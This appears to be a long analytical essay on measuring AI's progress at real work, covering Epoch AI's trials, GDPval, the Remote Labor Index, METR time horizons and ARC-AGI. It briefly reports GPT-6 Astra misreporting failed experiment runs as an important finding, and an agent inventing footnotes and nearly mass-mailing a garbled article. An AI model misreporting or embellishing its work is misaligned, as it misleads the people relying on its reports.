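| Task | Result in February 2026 | Chance of success by end of 2026 | Even chance by |
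|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model | Working site with wrong figures and missing features | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write an article from supplied data | Readable, but with so many errors that Ho would start again | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | Main text reached one site, with invented footnotes | 10% | Mid-2028 |

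The economic model has over forty parameters and is numerically unstable. Claude Code quickly built a site that looked right but gave very different predictions from the original. For the article, Claude Opus 4.5 received about forty comments over two rounds of feedback, the sort of help Ho gets from colleagues. It added the missing graphs and links, but its prose stayed stiff and it made new mistakes.

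The third task, copying and formatting an article, takes Ho two tedious hours. Claude couldn't reliably select and copy the text. ChatGPT's browser agent copied it but made up the footnotes. At one point, the agent's cursor hovered over the button to send the garbled article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

Ho finds writing an article easier than building the website, yet expected AI to become able to write one later. The website is well-defined software, and Ho could compare the length of the task with the trend in METR's time horizons. Writing had no trend to extrapolate. Ho also thought that AI companies would put more effort into programming, where the market is larger and success is easier to check. The dates are one person's guesses about three tasks, and the person who normally does those tasks judged the results, knowing that they came from AI. The guesses are still unusually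 useful because each includes a task, a standard and a date.

In October Epoch AI ran a larger trial, with 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and the planning of experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each of six models received roughly what a new employee would, including its own workspace and Google account, and had one attempt per task without human help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. If a model met all the requirements for a task, Epoch AI could hand that task over to it.

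By that standard the models failed every task. Hong and colleagues say a manager would have rejected each result or sent it back. They also warn against reading 65% as two-thirds of the way to automation, because the requirements the models met may have been the easier ones. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment in which it gave the models under test too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Much of the experiment may have been done correctly, but GPT-6 Astra wrongly reported these failures as an important finding about the models.

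Epoch AI left a basic charting task out of the October set because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and staff now partly automate that step. Removing the task makes room for harder questions, but it also removes the event a forecaster wants to record, which is AI taking over a task. If the charting task had stayed in with the other 11, AI would have taken over one task in twelve instead of none. A test that drops each task as AI masters it could show "no task automated" every year, even if AI eventually mastered every task.

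A further report in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of the six models it covered met the standard for an employee. The six included the two models ranked highest on Epoch AI's own index of general ability, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

### Why the tests disagree

GDPval and the RLI define their headline figures the same way, as the share of cases in which human judges consider AI's work at least as good as a professional's. Yet in the autumn of 2025 that share was 47.6% on GDPval and 2.5% on the RLI.

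The kind of work probably explains much of the difference. GDPval's occupations mostly produce text, spreadsheets and slides, which a language model can write directly or generate with a few lines of code. GDPval includes some audio, video and design files, but these are central to the RLI. Workers on RLI projects have to operate specialised programs and judge the result by eye or ear. Scores rose when the RLI's new setup let agents use those programs, although better models arrived at the same time.

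Whole projects also have more parts that can go wrong. Suppose a client rejects any work that misses one of ten requirements, and AI meets each requirement with the same probability, independently of the others. If that probability is 80%, AI completes 11% of projects. At 90% it completes 35%, and at 95% it completes 60%. Real requirements aren't independent, but the example shows how a model can do most of a job well and still score close to zero, and how that score can rise quickly once most of the parts work. In Epoch AI's trial, the best models met 65% of the requirements but finished no task.

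The acceptance standard alone can change a result substantially. GPT-5's work beat the expert's in 39% of GDPval comparisons. But if 29% of its losses were bad or catastrophic, about 18% of all its work was unfit for use, and a client who only needed usable work would have accepted the other 82%. The standard doesn't explain the RLI's low scores, because a client's willingness to accept slightly weaker work would raise them. It matters more for Epoch AI, whose staff know exactly how they want a chart to look and have no reason to accept less.

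In Epoch AI's trials, unlike in the other two, models had to gather context in a workspace and infer the house style from examples. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphics but still produced a cluttered one, while a staff designer drew a simple chart. RLI projects are self-contained, with a brief and a set of files. GDPval requests also contain everything the worker needs to know. When the researchers cut them to 42% of their original length, leaving out where to find data or how to approach the problem, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out what was missing.

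One kind of work at a travel agency could produce all these results. Given the customer's dates, a table of fares and a template, AI might quote a price as well as the agent does. If the job is a complete illustrated itinerary with maps and a short film, one bad map could make the whole thing unusable. If AI starts with no more background than a new employee, it has to learn from old emails that the customer never flies before noon. Someone who calls all three tasks "planning a trip" will find, in the same month, that AI matches the agent on some tests and falls far short on others.

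### Clean tasks and messy ones

Epoch AI's February essay cites this difference as an objection to using benchmarks as forecasts. GDPval was among the most expensive and realistic tests available, and models matched its experts within months, yet the economic effects of AI remained small. Ho attributes this to researchers wanting tests they can run automatically, quickly and often, which limits them to "clean" tasks with a clear end. They therefore measure progress where it is easy to measure and then generalise to messier work.

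The explanation only partly fits GDPval, since its main results come from experts who spend over an hour on each comparison. Its tasks are clean because someone has already worked out what needs doing and written it down. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, make a similar criticism of GDPval, the RLI and a third benchmark, APEX-Agents. They expect higher scores to go with greater usefulness, but consider the tasks too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that AI can do a whole digital profession. By this argument, even a score of 100% on the RLI would not show whether AI can talk to the client, notice that the brief is mistaken, or decide which project to take on.

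Scores are now rising on tests that AI used to fail, which is the best reply to the view that progress is confined to clean tasks. If it were, the rate on the RLI should have stayed near 2.5% while GDPval scores passed parity, but it rose about sixfold in less than a year. The near doubling between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is hard to attribute to the setup. The RLI's briefs are still tidier than most jobs, but its projects involve the kinds of files and software that held earlier models back.

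AI agents have also become better at operating a computer, which is where they failed in Ho's third task. OSWorld 2.0 tests multi-step work across several programs, with tasks that the newsletter Import AI (2026) calls far more complicated than those of the first version. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scores 72.6% and needs about 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and needed about 75 minutes. In the strategy game Slay the Spire, where an agent has to click through long sequences of decisions, the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty in six months. On the hardest setting, Mantell and Stewart put the best model's win rate at 20%, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players.

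These gains count against the strong version of the objection, that results on clean benchmarks are no guide to messier work, but they don't show how far AI lags behind on that work. AI matched professionals on GDPval by February 2026 but still scored below 16% on the RLI that summer, and one pair of tests isn't enough to tell whether parity on the RLI will follow in one year or five. Epoch AI's trials can't yet be used to estimate a rate of progress either, because the October tasks differed from Ho's three and the staff had dropped the one that AI could do. The trials' strongest evidence that humans have lost an advantage is the basic chart, which people at Epoch AI used to make and now often leave to Fable 5.1.

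## Measuring how fast the human advantage is lost

Epoch AI's staff saw AI take over one of their tasks, making basic charts, but one event isn't enough to measure a speed. The forecasting argument's third premise is that the set of tasks humans do better shrinks regularly enough to extrapolate. To test this, some researchers record the dates at which AI passes a human score. Others track the share of tasks AI does well enough, or the length of the tasks it can complete. These measures can suggest very different speeds, even when they come from the same data.

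### Dates at which AI passes a human score

In 2021 Douwe Kiela and co-authors published a widely copied chart of AI's best scores over time on several benchmarks. Each benchmark is scaled so that AI's first score is −1 and the human score is 0. The lines are steeper for newer benchmarks. AI took well over a decade to get close to the human score on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits from 1998, but only about a year on GLUE, a set of language tests from 2018.

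FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best AI system scored about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning scores are now too high to separate better systems from worse ones. But AI probably passed any single mathematician well before September 2026, because few mathematicians could solve many of the problems outside their own speciality.

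The dates also depend on which tests people choose to build. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) points out that designers often pick tasks that current models find hard and humans don't. For HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam, the designers filtered the questions against the best models of the day. Such choices partly determine how large the gap between humans and AI is when a benchmark launches and how fast it closes.

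Suppose AI advances one level of difficulty each year, and designers always set their tests two levels above it. Every test then lasts two years, however many harder levels remain. If designers start setting tests only one level above, each lasts one year, and progress looks twice as fast on a chart like Kiela's even though AI is improving at the same rate. Epoch AI says benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, roughly as we would expect if designers aim just beyond current models.

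Designers also have little reason to build a test on which every AI system would score zero for a decade. Crossing dates therefore come mostly from tasks that AI was about to learn. They are good evidence that humans no longer do particular tasks better than AI, but building more tests would raise the number of crossings per year even if AI progressed at a constant rate.

### The share of tasks that AI does well enough

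Mertens and colleagues at MIT reduced this bias by taking their tasks from O*NET. They used GPT-4 to select the tasks where a language model might cut the time needed by at least 10%. For 6,648 of these tasks, they collected one or two examples, each with all the information needed to complete it. Five language models from a pool of 41 attempted each example, and people with experience in the job gave more than 60,000 ratings of the results.

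The raters scored each result from 1 to 9 based on how a manager would see it. A 7 means the manager could use the result without edits, an 8 means it is as good as an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better. The table's second column covers all 41 models, some of them small or old. The other columns follow the best models of each period from the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025.

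| Standard | Share of results that meet it | Time for the failure rate to halve | Time for feasible task length to double | Projected success by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usable without edits (7 or more) | 60% | 2.2–2.8 years | 2.7 months | 88–97% |
| Average worker's quality (8 or more) | 49.7% | 2.3–3.1 years | 2.4 months | 85–96% |
| Better than an average worker's (9) | 27% | 3.2–4.5 years | 1.6 months | 78–91% |

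On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' share of usable results rose from 60% to just over 70% over five quarters. Longer tasks were only slightly harder. From a starting success rate of 60%, making a task ten times as long lowered success by about 6.6 percentage points. Newer models improved by similar amounts on short and long tasks.

Mertens and colleagues call this pattern a rising tide. The alternative is a crashing wave, in which AI goes from nearly always failing at tasks of a certain length to nearly always succeeding a year or two later. With a rising tide, workers would have years of warning, but few kinds of text work would be unaffected.

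The study is the broadest measurement so far of how fast humans are losing their advantage, and its raters' standards come close to measuring whether humans or AI do better. The share of results rated 8 or 9 estimates how often AI at least matches an average worker. However, the raters compared AI's work with a standard they had in mind, whereas GDPval's graders compared it with a professional's actual work.

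The tasks also favour AI. The screening removed work on which a language model would be little help, such as purely physical tasks. Each prompt had to be self-contained, so no model had to find a file, operate a program or ask a colleague a question. The 700-word limit on answers may have hurt the models on longer tasks, though 84% of answers were under 600 words. A projected success rate of 97% therefore applies to screened, self-contained tasks. The researchers consider their projections to be at the fast end of the likely range, because developers may not be able to keep increasing computing power at the past rate.

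### METR's time horizons

Kwa and colleagues introduced time horizons at METR, a research nonprofit. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes about an hour, and speeding up a financial tool with code for graphics chips takes about eight hours. A computer program scores every attempt.

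"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" (2025) measures the length of most tasks by the average time skilled people took when they succeeded. For each AI model, it fits an S-shaped curve relating success rate to task length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If that trend continued, AI would reach a horizon of one month of work (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031.

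A model's horizon doesn't mark the point at which humans become better than AI, because the people METR timed often failed too. On HCAST, the group of tasks that run from one minute to about 30 hours, they succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts, so a model that succeeds half the time may do as well as they did. The horizon also depends on whom METR times. On problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain it.

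At the task length where a model succeeds 50% of the time, it tends to have some tasks that it nearly always completes and others that it nearly always fails. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, an October 2026 reanalysis of METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian looked at repeated attempts by the same model at the same task. All the attempts ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if success depended only on the model and the task's length. This helps a forecaster who wants to count tasks, because a 50% success rate is closer to humans having lost their advantage on half the tasks than to their having partly lost it on all of them.

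In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and remeasured 14 models. The new set contains 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. The table gives the doubling times.

| Models released | Old set of tasks | New set of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The top right figure uses METR's old estimates for models from before 2023. Lower rows show faster growth, which suggests progress has sped up. But the change of tasks alone shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. The new tasks lowered the estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

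These differences in doubling time can shift a forecast by more than a year. On the new tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes, about five doublings short of a month of work. If the horizon doubles every 196 days, AI would reach a month in the summer of 2028. If it doubles every 131 days, AI would get there in September 2027, and if every 89 days, in February 2027.

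### Why the horizons are hard to measure

METR had human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. Across all the tasks, Nguyen and Fithian found that 29% of the lengths are an expert's estimate, because METR had no valid human times for them. By early 2026 the best models could also do nearly all the tasks, so few were hard enough to show the limits of what a model could do. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the specific number literally.

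Errors in the horizons don't necessarily distort the trend. If METR had overestimated every task's length by a factor of two, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with various assumptions about the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%.

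A factor of 2.3 is a little over one doubling. At one doubling every four months, it would move the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by about five months, which is tolerable in a forecast of several years. The doubling time itself could be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, because those tasks would then look too short compared with the easy ones. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

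The trend also has gaps because METR lacks the capacity to test every model release, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR added open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI is still improving exponentially on some tasks but remains weaker at those that require judgment.

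Newsroom America says that the original plot showed a doubling every four months. That fits METR's figure of 131 days (4.3 months) for models since 2023, but is shorter than the seven months in the 2025 paper. No comparable figure exists for work that is hard to check, and Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects such trends to remain difficult to establish.

### Why similar doubling times can hide different rates

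Mertens and colleagues found that feasible task length doubles every 2.7 months, and METR's figure since 2024 is 89 days, or 2.9 months. Although these doubling times are similar, AI improved much faster on METR's tasks. Converting success rates to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, helps explain why. On this scale 50% is 0, 60% is 0.41, 70% is 0.85 and 92% is 2.44. When log-odds rise steadily, the success rate follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly near 0% and 100% and fastest around 50%.

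Suppose that

log-odds of success = a + d × date + b × log₁₀(task length)

Here d is the gain per year, and b, which is negative, is the change when a task becomes ten times as long. To keep success constant as tasks get longer, the gain over time has to cancel the loss from length. Doubling a length adds 0.301 to its base-10 logarithm, so the doubling time in years is

0.301 × |b| / d

With Mertens and colleagues' main slope of −0.27, a gain of 0.36 a year gives a doubling time of 0.226 years, or 2.7 months. The same gain raises success from 60% to 70% in five quarters and to about 92% by early 2030. The team's halving times for the failure rate fit a slightly faster gain of about 0.44 a year and a slope of about −0.33 among the best models, which together also give a doubling time of 2.7 months.

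When Mertens and colleagues analysed METR's data in the same way, they got a slope of −1.08, which is four times as steep. With this slope, a gain of 0.36 a year gives a doubling time of about 11 months, and a gain of 0.44 gives about 9 months. AI would be improving as fast as on the O*NET tasks, but its horizon would seem to grow only a quarter to a third as fast.

One can also run the calculation backwards, from doubling time to annual gain. With a slope of −1.08, METR's doubling time of 89 days implies a gain of about 1.3 a year, roughly three to four times the gain on the O*NET tasks. At that rate, a task goes from 20% to 80% success in about two years, compared with nearly eight at the O*NET rate of 0.36 a year. The faster rate resembles a crashing wave and the slower one a rising tide, although the doubling times are almost the same.

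Even −1.08 may be too flat for a single model, because fitting one curve to weak and strong models together tends to flatten it. Kwa and colleagues found that the tasks a model can do with 80% success are about a fifth as long as those it can do with 50% success. That implies a slope of about −2, which would make the difference between the two sets of tasks larger still.

Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose faster than either. They went from 5% to 97.6% in 14 months, a gain of 6.6 log-odds, or 5.7 a year, which is about 13 to 16 times the rate on the O*NET tasks. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI revised the tier between the two scores. Part of the difference comes from the subject, since developers put great effort into mathematics and can check the answers, and part probably comes from designers choosing problems just too hard for current models.

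The formula breaks down where task length has little effect on success, because a value of b close to zero gives a doubling time close to zero even if AI is barely improving. Mertens and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of length in about half of their job families, including legal work and health care, and the Remote Labor Index shows no fall in success with length either. The team therefore prefers to measure progress by the change in success rates.

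A flat slope also partly explains why two measures of progress in their results seem to conflict. As the quality standard rises, the doubling time gets shorter, which looks like faster progress, but the failure rate takes longer to halve, which looks like slower progress. The slope for superior work is only −0.21, which shortens the doubling time. The failure rate halves more slowly because few results meet the standard to begin with. A gain of 0.44 log-odds removes a seventh of the failures when it raises success from 30% to 40%, but nearly a third when it raises success from 80% to 86%.

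### How small gains in reliability become long horizons

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes a simple mechanism that would make horizons grow exponentially. Suppose a task consists of n steps, AI makes an error on each with probability ε, and any error ruins the whole task. The chance of success is (1 − ε)ⁿ. For small ε, this falls to 50% when

n ≈ 0.69 / ε

An AI system that gets 99% of steps right can do about 69 steps before its chance of having made no mistakes falls to one half. At 99.5% it can do about 138, and at 99.9% about 690. Going from 99% to 99.9% looks like a small gain on a plot of the success rate per step, but it multiplies this horizon, the number of steps the system can do, by ten. If the error rate falls by a constant percentage each year, the horizon grows exponentially.

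The mechanism is too simple to be a full explanation. It implies that the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, but METR finds about a fifth. People and AI agents can also notice and correct their mistakes, and Kwa and colleagues think better recovery from errors is one of the main reasons horizons have grown. But the example shows that a graph of steeply rising horizons and a graph of success rates levelling off can describe the same progress.

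The graph that matters to a travel agency depends on the work. If an agent sends out one quote at a time and a colleague checks each one, cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.5% saves a little checking. If AI arranges a tour with 140 bookings and nobody checks them, the same improvement raises the chance of a tour with no errors from about 24% to 50%.

### Whether the loss has sped up

Forecasters who extrapolate a trend must decide how far back to start it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this choice on four measures: METR's horizons, Epoch AI's index of general ability, an index of mathematics scores, and WeirdML, a benchmark in which AI writes machine-learning programs. For each measure, the researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results and checked how well each curve predicted later results, mainly those from the next six months.

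On three of the measures, a single straight line from 2023 onwards predicted poorly. Two lines did best, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not especially trained their models for those conditions. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a change reliably.

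Epoch AI warns that the three measures consist mainly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can train models by reinforcement learning. The acceleration may not extend to work such as a home health aide's notes or a marriage counsellor's advice. Several curves that keep getting steeper predicted nearly as well as the two lines, so the data fit either a single switch to a faster but steady pace or an acceleration that is still going on.

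There may have been a second speed-up inside Anthropic. METR staff with access to the company's internal information studied how much AI is accelerating its research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that they found progress on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index was about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as before. The point estimate is 1.9 times (EconoTimes, 2026, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*), with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

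METR thinks AI probably caused much of the speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check this well. The finding also concerns benchmark scores at one company, so it doesn't show that AI is taking over ordinary office tasks twice as fast.

A change in the rate of improvement would considerably affect the projections for 2030. Mertens and colleagues' data end in the third quarter of 2025, when AI succeeded on about 70% of tasks of an hour and a half. If the log-odds of success kept rising by 0.36 a year, the success rate would reach about 92% in early 2030. If the yearly gain doubled from the end of the data onward, the rate would reach 98%, and AI would fail a quarter as often as it would with a constant gain. If the gain halved, for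 example because developers ran short of computing power, the rate would be about 84%.

### Whether equal steps on the scale are equal amounts of progress

Judging whether progress is speeding up or slowing down requires a scale on which every step represents the same amount of improvement. On the Celsius scale, for example, a rise from 10 to 11 degrees is as much warming as a rise from 30 to 31. Some critics argue that no measure of AI capability has this property. A pupil who scores 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than one who scores 4, but it would be absurd to call the first pupil 50% better. By this argument, AI scores can show which of two models is more capable, but not by how much, so they can't show whether progress is accelerating.

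The apparent rate of progress in time horizons depends on the scale used. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and raised the horizon from 320 minutes to roughly 720. Hardly anyone believes that this update was a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5, but it would be if every extra minute were an equal step in capability. If every doubling is an equal step, the update was a little over one step, compared with about six and a half from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. On that scale, horizons that double at regular intervals represent steady progress, and the steep upward curve comes from plotting them in minutes.

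The curve's shape may also depend more on how long tasks take people than on how AI improves. A problem that takes an expert ten minutes can take a novice weeks, though few would call the expert a thousand times as clever. If the time people need grows exponentially with a task's difficulty, an AI system that masters slightly harder tasks each year will have an exponentially growing horizon.

Nguyen and Fithian found direct evidence that multiplying the length of a task by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. They used the results of 26 AI systems to estimate how hard each of METR's tasks is for AI, then compared these estimates with the time people need. Difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement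 than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian also see no reason to assume that difficulty will rise steadily with the logarithm of time for tasks longer than those in the current set.

An uneven scale could also produce a false acceleration. METR's set combines a group of very short tasks with groups of longer ones. If the longer tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, scores will start rising faster when models reach them, even if the models improve at a constant rate. Epoch AI's index could have been distorted in a similar way if many of the newer tests reward the multi-step reasoning that reasoning models are trained for. In that case, the three measures might agree on an acceleration only because they share a distortion.

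The uneven stretch matters less for METR's trend than one might expect. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each system from its performance on all the tasks. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to the logarithms of METR's published horizons. The score has a definite unit, since a gain of one point raises the log-odds of success by the same amount on every task in the model. METR's line can therefore be read as steady growth in the ability to do METR's tasks, even if the label in minutes is unreliable. The critics can still object that this is ability at METR's tasks, not general capability.

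Forecasters can also choose a scale by how well it predicts. Epoch AI did this when it tested its curves on results it had not used to fit them. If a straight line on some scale keeps predicting results up to six months ahead, the scale is useful whether or not its units are equal. But most of the forecasts people want look much further ahead than six months.

Researchers can track the human-superior set without a scale of capability. If they use a fixed list of tasks weighted by hours, one percentage point represents the same amount of listed work throughout the series, which makes the past rate of loss easy to interpret.

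The projected rate still depends on which curve is fitted. On the O*NET tasks, success rose from 60% to 70% in five quarters. A straight line through those percentages gains 8 points a year and reaches 100% in the first half of 2029. A straight line through the same points in log-odds reaches 92% in early 2030 and 99% in about 2036. Mertens and colleagues tried another S-shaped curve and got similar results for 2030, but they caution that the choice of curve matters most near 100%. Five quarters of data between 60% and 70% aren't enough to tell whether the last few per cent will take months or a decade.

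## What the tasks still held by humans can and cannot tell us

Five quarters of success rates fit both an early and a late finish, so the tasks AI still fails are a natural place to look for clues. If those tasks share a feature that AI can't handle, progress should slow as they make up more of the list. If developers haven't tried hard to automate most of them, progress could continue at the same pace or even speed up.

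### What people still do better in late 2026

Some of the clearest cases are tasks where telling good work from bad takes judgment. Kinniment and colleagues included two in METR's November update. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers scored. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that the models were worse than humans at scoring arguments.

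AI is improving at the first task, designing evaluations. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", and a year earlier it rated models "clearly below the bar". The newer rating seems to conflict with the finding that not one design was useful, unless a design can be competent without being one METR would want to run. Whether the task still belongs on the list of things humans do better therefore depends on whether a forecaster's standard is competence or usefulness. Scoring philosophical arguments is difficult to assess because it has no answer key. Someone has to choose the people whose scores count as correct, and a model whose scores differ from theirs loses points even if its scores are better.

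Judgment is also hard to train by reinforcement learning. A computer can check a program or a proof immediately, but it may take years to find out whether a research direction was a good choice. OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. But the employees' tasks are both more difficult and harder to check, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the difficulty of checking.

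The gaps are subtle in one favourable account of a new model. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) writes that Claude Fable 5.2 is "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. From a single request, the model worked out how to control a small USB keyboard with light-up keys and wrote six games for it, though Mollick knew of no public instructions for doing so.

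Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, also told Fable to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment salespeople which park and water projects local governments are planning. To produce the first issues, it read public agendas from 201 cities and counties. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had produced the plan. He stopped the experiment before the launch, partly because he worried that the business would take customers' money and give them poor service. His test is good evidence that Fable can plan a business, but it doesn't show whether Fable can run one, which is longer and messier work.

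The third job was to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, which had 6,000 pages of reading. Fable built a website covering all 35 major works, which Mollick thinks would have taken people months. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the second was a childish game about ringing bells. When asked why a poem's rhythm mattered, Fable wrote confident interpretations that didn't take into account what Auden had said about the poem. Fable didn't catch any of these problems itself, but it fixed each one within minutes once Mollick pointed it out.

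Mollick admits that he may not have explained what he wanted, and a human designer might also have needed several drafts. Still, the weakness resembles the one METR found. Fable was better at making the website than at judging it. O*NET's task statements rarely separate making something from judging it, so "design a course website" could leave the human-superior set while humans are still better at noticing that the website is dull.

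People also keep their lead over AI on many long projects that involve unwritten context or specialised software. The best agent on the Remote Labor Index failed five out of six freelance projects, and in November Hong found that none of six leading models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. The scores on OSWorld 2.0 suggest that operating ordinary programs is a shrinking part of that lead.

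There is less evidence about physical work. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index leave it out, and so does Mollick's definition of general AI, along with work that involves dealing with other people. The BEHAVIOR Challenge of 2025 tested robots on 50 simulated household chores, and the winning entry scored 26%, with partial credit for unfinished chores. This is weak evidence of how far behind robots are now, because the result is a year old and a simulated kitchen is easier to reset than a real one.

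### Moravec's paradox and jaggedness

Moravec's paradox is a well-known explanation for why physical work should remain hard to automate. In 1988 Moravec observed that it was easier to make a computer match an adult at intelligence tests or draughts than to give it a one-year-old's perception and movement. He gave the same reason for this as for the landscape of human competence. Evolution has had far longer to improve sight and movement than abstract thought, so we are good enough at walking across a cluttered room that it feels easy.

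If that explanation is right, AI should take longest to match humans at their oldest skills. Roofing fits this prediction, but several other tasks don't. By 2017, AI's error rate at sorting photographs was half the average person's. In 2026, AI was more persuasive than champion debaters in typed conversation and proved the Riemann hypothesis. Recognising objects and persuading people are much older skills than research mathematics, yet AI didn't take longer to learn them.

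The amount of training data may explain this better. The internet contains a lot of text and pictures, but few records of how hard a roofer's hand presses on a tile. On this view, robots are behind because nobody has collected enough examples, and they could catch up quickly if someone did. The paradox may also look stronger than it is because people remember striking cases, such as a computer that wins at chess but can't pick up a chess piece, more than tasks that are easy for both people and machines or hard for both.

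The broader pattern is called jaggedness, meaning that AI's ability varies widely across tasks that people find equally hard. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives an example. The company's model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, and finished a Pokémon game, but did badly on a set of simple two-dimensional puzzle games.

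Human abilities tend to go together, so an employer can guess that someone who proves theorems would also learn a puzzle game quickly, but a forecaster can't make the same guess about AI. The remaining tasks are also becoming harder to describe. Mollick says AI's jaggedness is no longer about simple errors or made-up facts, which were easy to list and test for.

### Chollet's criterion and the ARC-AGI tests

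By Chollet's criterion, a single task that is easy for ordinary people and hard for AI is enough to show that general AI hasn't arrived. The criterion leaves out tasks that most people also find hard, so AI could meet it while still designing worse evaluations than METR's researchers.

Chollet created the ARC-AGI tests to look for such tasks. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The third version consists of games without instructions. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and a set of permitted actions at each step, and has to discover the rules and even the goal by playing.

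| Version | Released | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 76% (OpenAI's o3, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 24% (best contest entry, 2025) | 91% (best contest entry, December 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% (best model at launch) | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026) |

The contest results come from the ARC Prize, an annual competition in which entrants' systems run offline on limited hardware. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed the 85% threshold on ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles in 2026. The ability to build such systems isn't confined to the largest developers. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that used an openly available model and scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard in a nine-hour run on one graphics processor. The system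 tested guesses about each game with short sequences of actions and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts.

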